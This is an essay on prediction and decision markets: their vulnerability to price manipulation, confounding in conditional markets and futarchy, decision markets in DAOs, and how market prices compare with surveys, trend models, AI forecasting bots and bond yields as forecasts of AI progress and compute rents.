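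Later experiments make the 2006 study less reassuring. It built on a 1988 market design in which traders had appeared to pool scattered information. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) repeated the 1988 experiment with a larger sample and mostly failed to reproduce its findings, though traders did pool information under a modified design. Porter himself was among those who challenged the idea that markets resist manipulation. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reported laboratory evidence that determined manipulators with enough money could mislead people who relied on the price.

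In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran an experiment on a real site, Manifold, because laboratory markets have few traders and artificial questions. Manifold hosts thousands of markets and uses a play currency, which users could convert into donations to charity at the time. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they chose 817 markets, many of them about AI, and randomly assigned each to one of three groups. In the first group they bought "yes" until the price had risen by five percentage points, in the second they bought "no" until it had fallen by five, and in the third they did not trade. Because the assignment was random, any lasting difference in average price between the groups had to come from their trades.

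| Time after the trade | Gap between the "yes" and "no" groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Other traders undid a quarter of the five-point change in the first week and less than half of it in two months. After a week, prices were still nearly four points too high or too low on average. The researchers excluded markets where a five-point move would have cost more than 200 units of the play currency, or $2.

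The result surprised people who knew the earlier literature, because Wolfers and Zitzewitz had concluded in 2004 that manipulation had little effect beyond a short transition. In an experiment with racetrack bets, published in 1998, the effect vanished within about 20 minutes. But racetrack bettors probably agree more on what the odds should be, and they soon find out who is right. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, prices correct more slowly when traders disagree and when they learn from the price. If traders see a contract rise from 50 to 55 cents and conclude that someone has new information, they have no reason to push the price back down.

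The differences between markets fit that account. Where Metaculus had the same question, so that traders could check the price against an outside estimate, 47% of the price change reversed within a week, compared with 23% elsewhere. The reversal was 33% in markets with more traders than the median and 17% in the others. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, 56 on average, only 37% of the change had reversed after a week. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers could not assign traders or Metaculus questions at random.

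To test whether people correct prices faster with real money at stake, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated their experiment on 110 markets that Manifold briefly offered in a currency users could exchange for dollars. They moved each price by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap between the groups seemed to close somewhat faster than in the main experiment, but it was still there on every day they recorded.

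Manifold's markets are similar in size to the ones on compute prices. Those in the main experiment had 27 traders on average and the dollar ones about 14, while the contract on a $7.00 H200 rent had 39. A contract that settles next week on Ornn's index should recover fairly quickly from manipulation because traders can compare it with today's rent. They have no such check for a year-end contract on rents, or for one on what AI will be able to do in 2028. Moving the price by the same amount would cost a manipulator far more in a very large market. Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts that the change would also last longer, because reversing it would cost the other traders more.

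Suspicion of manipulation can make a market less useful even when nobody is manipulating it. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) ran an experiment in which managers could base their decisions on a market price. The managers made too little use of the price when manipulators were present, and suspicion alone was enough to worsen their decisions. A lender who has heard that a $16 trade can move a forecast by four points may reasonably ignore the forecast, even when it is accurate.

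### Who has acted on a price?

Kalshi's first big attempt at a useful public forecast was a set of weekly contracts on vaccinations and COVID-19 cases, offered when it launched in July 2021. These were the consistent and specific questions that experts had asked for. According to Asterisk, the contracts drew about $8,000 each. That was close to the median for Kalshi contracts in Bürgi and colleagues' sample, but Schwarz considers it too little for a credible forecast. Several forecasts missed badly. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one contract gave Germany a 3% chance of having more than 35,000 cases in late December, and Germany passed that number. One surprise doesn't prove that 3% was wrong, since about three in a hundred events given a 3% chance should happen.

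Schwarz found no hospital system or public health body that had adopted the forecasts. Better accuracy might not have changed this. Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts on health, technology and global risks for more than ten years, but Schwarz calls their institutional impact minimal. Contracts on climate and natural disasters attracted neither traders nor the agencies that respond to such events.

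Astral Codex Ten discusses several possible reasons why prediction markets are not used more. Some potential users may not know that the prices exist. In January 2026, traders had put $6 million into a contract whose price implied a 20% chance that Iran's supreme leader would lose power by the end of the month, but most articles about the protests there did not mention it. Other potential users may have no use for the prices, because few officials would change their plans much if the chance were 40% instead of 20%. Exchanges also seldom list the questions on which important disagreements depend. One of the essay's examples is whether selling American chips to China would help it win the AI race, which is hard to turn into a contract that anyone could settle.

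The Fed paper shows that staff at one powerful institution take the prices seriously. It recommends them to policymakers as an addition to surveys and futures, but that doesn't show that a price has changed a decision. Schwarz thinks that energy traders and shipping companies benefited most from contracts on the 2026 Iran war, and that businesses could have used those on tariffs. In the summer of 2025, a contract on a trade agreement between the US and China mostly stood between 60% and 80% before the two governments reached one. An importer deciding whether to bring in stock early could have used that figure, but Schwarz doesn't name a company that did.

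His clearest example is his own decision in February 2020 to cancel a trip after learning about COVID-19 from Metaculus. The trip would have left him stranded. Like Ford's managers when they considered the vacuum cleaner, he already had a decision to make and could easily see which choice the forecast favored. A university team choosing when to rent chips is in much the same position, if the contract covers the right chip and month.

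## From a price to a decision: purchases and conditional contracts

The university team that needs 40,000 H200-hours can reserve them now at a fixed price or rent them later at the spot price. A forecast of the spot price helps the team only if it sometimes changes that choice. Economists call the expected saving from better choices the "value of information". In *My Best Idea*, Hanson names this concept as one of the ideas behind his market proposals and traces the theory to the 1920s.

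Suppose a provider offers to reserve compute at $5.00 an hour. The team thinks the spot rent will be either 30% higher, at $6.50, or 30% lower, at $3.50, with equal probability (all figures invented). Without a forecast, reserving and waiting both cost $5.00 an hour on average. A team that knew which would happen would reserve before a rise and wait before a fall, paying $4.25 on average. Perfect foresight would save it 75 cents an hour, or $30,000 in total.

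An imperfect forecast sometimes leads the team to the wrong option. If it does so with probability *e*, whichever way the rent goes, the forecast is worth

½ × hours × gap between the two prices × (1 − 2*e*).

Say the forecast's errors follow a bell curve and half of them exceed 10% of the fixed price, which is roughly how inaccurate Kalshi's GPU contracts were two days before closing. The result depends heavily on how far apart the options are:

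| Gap between fixed price and spot price | Value of a perfect forecast | Chance that the real forecast misleads | Value of the real forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% ($1.50) | $30,000 | 2% | $28,700 |
| 5% ($0.25) | $5,000 | 37% | $1,300 |

The gap shrinks by a factor of six, but the forecast loses more than 95% of its value because less money is at stake and 50-cent errors can easily outweigh a 25-cent difference.

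Even $28,700 overstates the value of the market price. The team has to commit weeks or months ahead, when errors are probably larger, and it can look up the current rent for free. If the current rent alone would lead the team to the right option three times in four, it is already worth $15,000, and the market price adds only $13,700. If a provider offered $3.40, any forecast would be worthless, because the team would reserve whatever rent it expected.

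### Contracts that depend on a policy

The team's choice has almost no effect on the rent, whereas a government acts because it hopes to change the outcome. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A government considering whether to require this wait would want to know how likely a serious incident is with and without it.

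An exchange could list two conditional contracts, each paying $1 if a serious incident happens within two years. The exchange refunds trades in the first if the ministry doesn't impose the wait, and trades in the second if it does. The difference between the two prices looks like the effect of the wait on the chance of an incident.

Hanson, in *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002, builds the same thing without refunds. In the ministry's case, an exchange would sell four claims together for $1: incident and wait, incident and no wait, no incident and wait, no incident and no wait. Exactly one of them will pay $1, so the exchange takes no risk. Traders then buy and sell the claims separately, and

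P(incident, given the wait) = price of "incident and wait" / price of "wait".

If those prices are 12.5 cents and 50 cents, the probability is 25%. Hanson's own example was whether moving US troops would make a war more likely.

Conditional markets are older than these slides. *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems* (Berg and Rietz, 2003) illustrates them with the 1996 US presidential race, on which the Iowa Electronic Markets had run contracts. Under futarchy, Hanson's more ambitious proposal for government, citizens would still democratically choose a measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt whichever policies traders expected to raise it. He has also suggested smaller uses. In one, described by Open Philanthropy (2014), an aid organisation would choose between projects, such as one to purify water, by how much traders expected each to reduce deaths.

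### How a helpful policy can look harmful

In this example, the ministry has tested the newest models in private and has a good idea whether the world is dangerous or safe. Traders know all the figures below, but not which world they are in.

| | Dangerous world | Safe world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the ministry imposes the wait | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of an incident with the wait | 30% | 5% |
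| Risk of an incident without it | 40% | 10% |

The wait reduces the risk in both worlds. But if the ministry imposes it, the world is probably dangerous, with odds of four to one. The contract that stands only with the wait is therefore worth

0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25 cents,

and the contract that stands only without it is worth

0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16 cents.

Imposing the wait regardless of the state of the world would give a risk of 17.5%, and never imposing it would give 25%. Anyone who read the market prices as effects would wrongly conclude that the wait adds nine percentage points of risk. Traders have priced the contracts correctly, but the prices reflect what a decision to impose the wait would reveal about the world. The ministry needs to know how the wait itself would change the risk.

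Statisticians call this confounding, because a hidden factor (the danger) affects both the policy and the outcome. The blogger Anders_H gave a similar example in 2015 in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*. In it, electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would make no difference to the risk of a nuclear attack, yet the conditional probabilities of an attack were one third and one quarter.

### Is the flaw fundamental or minor?

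In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued that conditional markets give causal answers only if somebody pays to make them do so. People with high levels of vitamin D, for example, are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest the vitamin itself helps only a little. Like the 56% figure, a conditional price measures a correlation, which other factors may partly explain.

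Even if the ministry is bound to do whatever the market favours, so that its private knowledge no longer matters, the market can favour the worse option. Dynomight illustrates this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Traders buy contracts on each coin landing heads. When the market closes, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice by one percentage point, but traders will pay more for B because someone may discover which way it lands before the market closes. If it always lands heads, they win, and if it always lands tails, its price collapses and they get their money back.

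A little arithmetic shows how small that chance can be. Let *r* be the probability that the secret comes out before the decision, and suppose that the organiser flips B if it doesn't. The bet on B is void only if the secret comes out and is bad, so it stands with probability 1 − 0.41*r*. It wins with probability 0.59. The fair price is therefore

0.59 / (1 − 0.41*r*) dollars.

With no chance of discovery, coin B's price is 59 cents. Anything above about a 4% chance raises it past coin A's 60 cents, and an even chance raises it to 74 cents. In the original example, the wrong choice lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But at 74 cents, coin B would also beat a coin known to land heads 70% of the time, and choosing B would then lower the chance of heads by 11 points whenever the secret stays hidden. A ministry could make the same error by preferring an untried safety rule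 to a familiar one just because news about the untried rule might arrive before the decision.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money site Manifold, set up this market, with the truth about coin B to be revealed 24 hours before the close. Traders priced B at 90%, according to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. The newsletter accepts the result but compares it to gerrymandering, as a real defect that careful design can limit. It objects that real traders never know the odds so exactly, and that real policies seldom have a secret due to come out just before the decision.

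In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson also accepts that the coin prices are badly biased. He argues that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then appears, and somebody uses that information to decide, so he advises avoiding that sequence. His earlier *Decision Selection Bias* gives an example in which the market wrongly favours keeping a chief executive, but he designed it as a worst case and found the problem rare when he varied the assumptions.

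A reader's reply under Dynomight's essay supports Hanson on timing. The incentive to overbid weakens as the decision approaches, because someone whose own purchase would tip the decision can no longer assume that other people have checked the coin. Suppose a trader who believes that a coin has a 40% chance of heads accidentally pushes its price from 40 to 51 cents, and the organiser flips any coin priced above 50 cents. With minutes left, the trader would be sensible to sell.

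Dynomight also offers a theorem that no payout formula can fix the problem if the organiser refunds bets below some price. Two traders might agree about everything that will happen if the market goes ahead, but disagree about what would happen if it didn't. Every formula gives them the same expected payout, so they will bid the same amount, and the price can't reflect their disagreement. The theorem covers one market at a time, and a twin contract covers the missing case, but the ministry's twin contracts still put the two options in the wrong order.

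The two sides mostly agree on the arithmetic and differ over how many real decisions resemble the coins. For AI policy, Dynomight has the stronger argument. Officials may hold test results that traders can't see, and a rule takes months to write, during which new models appear and may change officials' minds. Hanson's dangerous sequence is the normal way to make such a decision. Dynomight would still like more conditional markets, but would read them as sceptically as any other observational statistic.

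### What the remedies cost

Randomizing the decision removes confounding, as randomizing treatment does in a medical trial. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson imagines a government that rolls two dice and, on a double one, flips a coin to decide whether to change the policy. Contracts that stand only after a double one would have the correct prices, 17.5 cents with the wait and 25 cents without it. But the exchange would refund these contracts 35 times out of 36, and if an accident followed a coin toss, a minister might have to explain that the government had made the decision that way.

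Hanson prefers a cheaper version, in which the government randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have adopted. A commenter asked whether the contract would then have to depend specifically on a random rejection. In the example of the wait, it would. If the 5% simply joins all the other cases without a wait, the price of the no-wait contract moves only from 16 to 17 cents. A contract that stands only after a random rejection would cost

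0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34 cents,

because it covers just those occasions when the ministry had wanted to act. Next to the 25 cents for occasions when it did act, this correctly shows that the wait helps. The condition would be met only once in forty times, however.

Randomness also deals with the problem that traders can gain by lying. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) describe a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance and wind two fifths. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only one third. If the expert corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, the solar market is void, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses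 solar, the worse investment, and the expert earns a reward for the corrected solar forecast. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) credits Sandholm and Othman with showing that even a neutral, fully informed trader can profit this way.

A laboratory that wanted to avoid the mandatory wait could exploit the same loophole. It could buy the contract that pays if an incident occurs with the wait in place, pushing up the price until the wait looked dangerous. If the ministry then decided against the wait, the exchange would refund the laboratory, which would lose only some interest.

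Chen and colleagues proved that a market can give every trader a strict reason to be honest only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The organiser must also divide each payment by the chance that the chosen option had. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will work equally hard on all the questions if any of them might be marked and those less likely to be marked count for more.

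The chance of choosing a bad option can be tiny, but *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that this makes rewards volatile and exposes the organiser to large worst-case losses. If an option has a 1% chance of being chosen, payments for it must be a hundred times as large. The sponsor of a yes/no market who could normally lose at most $6,931 could then lose $693,100 if that option were chosen. Chen and colleagues also describe a way to avoid choosing at random, in which the organiser asks one expert for a recommendation and bases the expert's reward on how the recommended action turns out. This method doesn't pool the knowledge of many people.

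Another remedy is for the ministry to publish its test results. The two contracts would then trade at 30 and 40 cents in the dangerous world, or at 5 and 10 cents in the safe one, and either pair of prices would show that the wait helps. Hanson would instead let people who have the ministry's information trade on it. Both options give up confidentiality, and trading by officials would conflict with the insider rules that Kalshi now enforces. An official who held contracts would also have a financial interest in the decision.

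Changing the timing is a less demanding remedy. Hanson advises governments to announce when they will decide, measure prices over a short period just before, and pay traders extra to reveal their information before that period starts. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the market can offer three options at each step: impose the wait, reject it, or decide later. Neither approach helps if officials still know more than traders. A price that becomes reliable only in the final hours also comes too late to shape the drafting of a law, and a short measuring period gives manipulators a convenient target.

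The chance of a refund also makes the problem of tied-up money worse. Suppose a conditional contract costs 50 cents, a trader thinks it is worth 60, and there is an even chance that the condition will be met. The expected profit is only 10% of the stake, less than half of what the money would earn in a savings account at 4% over five years, so the trader doesn't correct the price. *Designing Information Markets for Decision Making* (2005) is more optimistic about thin trading. In its model, decision-makers willingly subsidise such markets, and tying the decision to the price usually attracts more trading. The ministry would still have to fund the subsidy and commit to basing its decision on the price.

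### What people have tried

Metaculus has done the most to make conditional forecasts common. Its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains the format with a pair of questions about Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Forecasters gave Alphabet, which owns Google, a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion in market value if Bing reached a 5% market share, and a 44% chance if it didn't. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition comes true.

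According to the announcement, such pairs will help people understand the impact of events and policies, but the 12-point difference can't be read as Bing's impact, because a general decline in Google's search engine would both raise Bing's share and lower Alphabet's value. Metaculus then ran a *Conditional Cup* (2023) until the end of 2024. Schwarz, in Asterisk, mentions serious technical barriers for forecasters. A Forecasting Research Institute project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023 came closer to a decision-maker's needs, because it applied the value of information to conditional questions about AI risk.

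Manifold users have also used prices to make decisions. In a best-of-seven match of rock, paper, scissors, a user called Tumbles locked in each move in advance, and the crowd played whichever move had the highest price in a market on winning the match. The crowd won 4–3. This is weak evidence for futarchy, since a crowd choosing at random would win such a match half the time. *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* describes a better design, in which people bet on the results of the author's randomised self-experiments, so confounding was not an issue. The experiments produced only two results, and the author calls the statistics very bad practice.

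The largest real use of decision markets is in cryptocurrency. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is an online group that holds money in common and usually makes decisions by a vote of its token holders. *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, published in October 2026 by the cryptocurrency company Galaxy, reports that decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs.

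MetaDAO is the best-known platform. For each proposal, it opens a "pass" market and a "fail" market in the group's token, as Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model* explains. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* says a proposal passes if the token's average price over time is more than 3% higher in the pass market than in the fail market. A token that averaged $10.00 in the fail market, for example, would need to average more than $10.30 in the pass market. Small decisions, such as a new mascot, can't plausibly move the price by that much, so the method suits only large ones.

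Trading was modest at first. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* counted $2.26 million in total trading after a new version launched in May 2024. One group, Sanctum, attracted 1,648 participants over four proposals, though some may have come in the hope of free tokens. According to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*, MetaDAO began lending part of each new project's trading funds to its decision markets in late 2025, the kind of subsidy that the 2005 model predicted.

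Blockworks reports that any three members of a group of six people can remove or cancel a proposal, although the markets formally make all the decisions. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* gives a good reason for such a check. It describes several ways a proposer could raise the pass price above the fail price without creating matching value for token holders, and concludes that the system can't yet run without human reviewers.

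MetaDAO has advantages that a ministry lacks. Its goal is the price of a token, which everyone can see immediately, and the decision follows automatically from the trading. A ministry would have to wait two years to learn whether a serious incident had happened, and argue about what counted as serious. The $50.5 million shows that some people will let market prices decide how their money is used. Finding out whether those groups decide better than they would have by voting would require a comparison group.

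### When the decision follows the price

Instead of using conditional contracts, a ministry might watch the price of an ordinary contract on a serious incident. Suppose it promises to impose the wait whenever the price is 20 cents or more. Traders put the risk at 25% without the wait and 17.5% with it, and nobody has private information. If the price were 25 cents, the ministry would impose the wait, so the contract would be worth only 17.5 cents and traders would sell. They would buy at 17.5 cents, because the ministry would not impose the wait and the contract would be worth 25 cents. No price away from the threshold matches what the contract would be worth given the ministry's response.

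Traders might settle at 20 cents if they were unsure whether the price would be above or below the threshold on the day, and put the chance of a wait at two thirds. If the danger then grew, to 30% without the wait and 19% with it, the price could stay at the ministry's threshold of 20 cents because traders had become more confident that the ministry would act. Conditional contracts avoid this problem because their values don't depend on how likely the ministry is to act, provided that something else has dealt with the confounding.

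*Carroll Mechanisms* mentions elections as another case, since voters may respond to a forecast of the result. Forecasts of compute prices could also affect the prices themselves if large buyers came to trust them. If a forward curve showed rents rising, laboratories might reserve chips early, leaving fewer for the spot market and contributing to the rise. Companies might also respond by building data centres, but those would lower rents only after most of today's contracts had settled.

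This feedback also makes it harder to judge a forecast by its record. If a price of 40 cents leads a ministry to wait, and waiting prevents an incident, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16. A price of 10 cents before an uneventful year gets 0.01, which is much better, even though only the 40-cent forecast was useful.

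## How market prices compare with other forecasts of AI progress

Prediction markets seldom offer contracts on how soon AI will reach a given level of ability, but there are plenty of other forecasts. Forecasting platforms and expert panels collect people's estimates, modellers extend past trends, and AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. None of these methods needs traders to stake money, so they can cover obscure questions and dates many years away.

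### Asking people

On Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability and receive a score once the outcome is known. For yes/no questions, the site publishes the median forecast, giving recent predictions more weight. In July 2026, its users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the site's summer cup and a 95% chance that one would win a cup before 2030 (Astral Codex Ten, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). A bot was in the lead by 20 August (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026), and AI systems finished first and second in September (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). The miss was small, but forecasters have often underestimated AI in this way.

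The Forecasting Research Institute has run an expert panel called LEAP since June 2025. It has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that members spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers in the first three rounds. A ministry that has to justify a decision can use those explanations, whereas a market price comes without any. But a panel's forecasts can go out of date between surveys.

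Panels can also produce numbers that are easy to misread. One LEAP question asked what percentage of panellists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of the world at the end of 2030. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a tenth of the panel to choose "rapid", so the answers aren't probabilities of each outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers pointed out the error, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

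In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about long-term risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that experts predicted AI progress since early 2025 better than superforecasters did, but that both groups underestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

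The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

A less exclusive group did better on some questions. Around the end of 2024, 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter, forecast AI's progress over the following year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecast was close on several benchmarks but far too low on revenue. It was $16 billion for three leading laboratories, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The group also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating in each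 of three areas, giving 60%, 30% and 65%. OpenAI raised all three, so the group's average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% each time.

### Extending a trend

A trend model takes a measurement of AI, such as a test score or the length of task a system can finish, and projects its past growth forward. The forecaster must decide which years to include and whether to assume growth will continue at the same rate. Todd says his forecasts in early 2025 were too cautious because he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

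FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems with answers that a computer can check, shows how much such choices matter. At the end of 2024, the best score was 2% before OpenAI announced its o3 model and 24% afterwards. A year later it was 40.7%. Because a score can't exceed 100%, a straight line is a poor model. A common alternative is to draw the line in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

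On this scale, going from 2% to 40.7% is a rise of 3.5, and the same rise over another year would lead to 96% at the end of 2026. Starting instead from 24%, a figure from within days of the 2% one, the rise is only 0.8, and repeating it would lead to 60%.

| Forecast of the best FrontierMath score | For the end of | Forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the 421 forecasters | 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
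| Median implied by a Manifold market | 2025 | about 56% | 40.7% |
| Todd, as a member of LEAP | 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
| Log-odds trend starting from 2% | 2026 | 96% | 94% by September |
| Log-odds trend starting from 24% | 2026 | 60% | 94% by September |

The Manifold figure comes from an undated set of prices in *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025*. Traders gave a 38% chance to a score of at least 65% and only a 12% chance to the range that contained the result. This is the only case here in which a market and a survey forecast the same AI benchmark, and the survey was more accurate. But a single small market is weak evidence about markets in general, and its traders expected too much, whereas the usual mistake is to expect too little. Todd made his forecast after joining LEAP in August 2025, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel.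 The two trend forecasts were calculated with hindsight, so the success of the first shows only that a simple method could have worked.

Trend-based scenarios have overestimated the pace of AI progress as well as underestimated it. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, predicted that AI would automate most AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two members of the group behind the scenario, found that measured progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised their estimate to about 75%. Todd still counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period, because most others underestimated progress by a larger margin.

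A more serious objection is that benchmark trends may overstate how well AI does real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projected task lengths with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projections based on benchmarks were 33 times too long for OpenAI's tasks and 41 times too long for Google's. Some gap is unsurprising because real research is messier than a test, but if a funder read "a month of human work" off such a chart, the system might reliably manage only about a day. An event contract on the same benchmark would have the same problem even if it were priced perfectly.

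### AI systems that forecast

An AI forecaster is usually a general model inside a program that has the model search for evidence, consider the question from several angles and combine the results. Astral Codex Ten asked one for the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It read 212 sources in five minutes, cost $8 and estimated 7%. A rival system estimated 8.8%. A human superforecaster, whose work would normally take weeks and cost thousands of dollars, estimated 5% to 10%. Nobody will know for years which forecast was best.

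Shorter-term questions allow a real test. In summer 2026 Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025. On this logarithmic scale, a deficit of 20 points means that the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to the actual outcome, and 0.26 points means about a quarter of one per cent less. If the teams were equally skilled, chance would 94% of the time produce a gap of at least 0.26 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

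The evidence from ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters, is more disputed. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The median superforecaster on LEAP had expected AI to beat that benchmark by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone. The institute has acknowledged that its baseline is old and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

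*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a more important problem with comparing these systems to markets. On questions taken from prediction platforms, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, so a system can score well by copying it. Of 527 entries, 442 did worse than that price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Without such a correction, 527 tests at the 5% level would produce about 26 false successes if every entry were exactly as good as the price. A funder therefore can't infer from a good score on these questions how a system will do where no market exists.

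Forecasting bots are still weak at predicting AI progress. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), leading human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. If the September solution holds up, that forecast will get a Brier score of 0.90. A long list of such misses can make forecasters look worse than they are, because the misses aren't independent. If AI improves faster than expected, forecasts of mathematics, coding and revenue will all be too low, so ten misses may reflect only two or three separate surprises.

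Governments also need political forecasts. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that even people who predicted the technology well have a worse record on politics. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters about a US–China treaty to slow AI, with checks on data centres, and they put its probability at 1% and 2.2%. The blog's author, who supports such a treaty, doubted that they could judge anything so unusual. He may be right, but forecasts won't improve many decisions if people trust them only when they like the answer.

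### What ordinary investors seem to expect

Bonds offer a check that doesn't depend on anyone's forecasting skill or on small exchanges. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in work first published in 2023 that the prospect of transformative AI should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. In a simple version of the theory,

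real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth + annual risk of extinction,

where γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Low long-term rates would then mean that investors expected neither outcome soon. The argument gets round a difficulty with event contracts on catastrophe, which nobody can collect on. Someone who expects the end of the world can borrow and spend the money now.

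But how much probability could low rates hide? Suppose γ is 1 and growth will average 2% a year for 30 years, except for a 10% chance that AI raises it to 10%. Leaving out impatience, which is the same in both cases, investors would pay

0.9 × *e*^(−0.02 × 30) + 0.1 × *e*^(−0.10 × 30) ≈ 49.9 cents

for a dollar in 30 years, compared with 54.9 cents if there were no such chance. That raises the interest rate by only 0.3 percentage points. At even odds of an AI boom, the rise would be 2 points. Bond prices can therefore count against the view that investors are confident of a boom, but they can barely distinguish a 10% chance from none, and many other things move long-term rates by 0.3 points.

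In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied how US bond yields changed around major model releases in 2023 and 2024, rather than the level of rates. Long-term yields, including those on inflation-protected government bonds, typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In theory, yields should have risen if a release had made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction.

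In their model, investors may have lowered their expectations of consumption growth, or come to see extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely. In the 30-year example, a fall of a tenth of a percentage point would match a drop in the chance of a boom from 10% to about 7%. Other explanations fall outside the model. A release might disappoint investors who had expected a better one, or AI might shift income towards wealthy shareholders, who save more of it and so push rates down. Since there were few major releases, economic news in the same weeks could also account for part of the pattern. The releases were of AI models from 2023 and 2024, so the result doesn't show how investors would react to AI that solves famous open problems.

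### From chip rents to a capability forecast

A market price can be an input to a trend model, so markets and forecasts need not compete. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* splits growth in training compute into spending, the price of computation, and the length of training runs, with better algorithms as a further multiplier. A market in chip rents is relevant only to the price of computation.

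Take a developer with a fixed $59.4 million to spend, which would buy the 21.6 million H100-hours of the training run described earlier at $2.75 an hour. Suppose a market ladder gives a median rent of $2.75 for next year, with a one-in-ten chance of less than $1.80 and a one-in-ten chance of more than $4.20. An H100 running at about 40% of its peak speed does roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so

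training compute = (budget / rent) × 1.4 × 10¹⁸.

The last step needs a trend model. Suppose that the log-odds of success on some test have risen by 2 for every tenfold increase in compute, and that the median case scores 50%. The ladder and the trend are both invented.

| H100 rent | GPU-hours | Operations | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.80 | 33.0 million | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 59% |
| $2.75 | 21.6 million | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 50% |
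| $4.20 | 14.1 million | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 41% |

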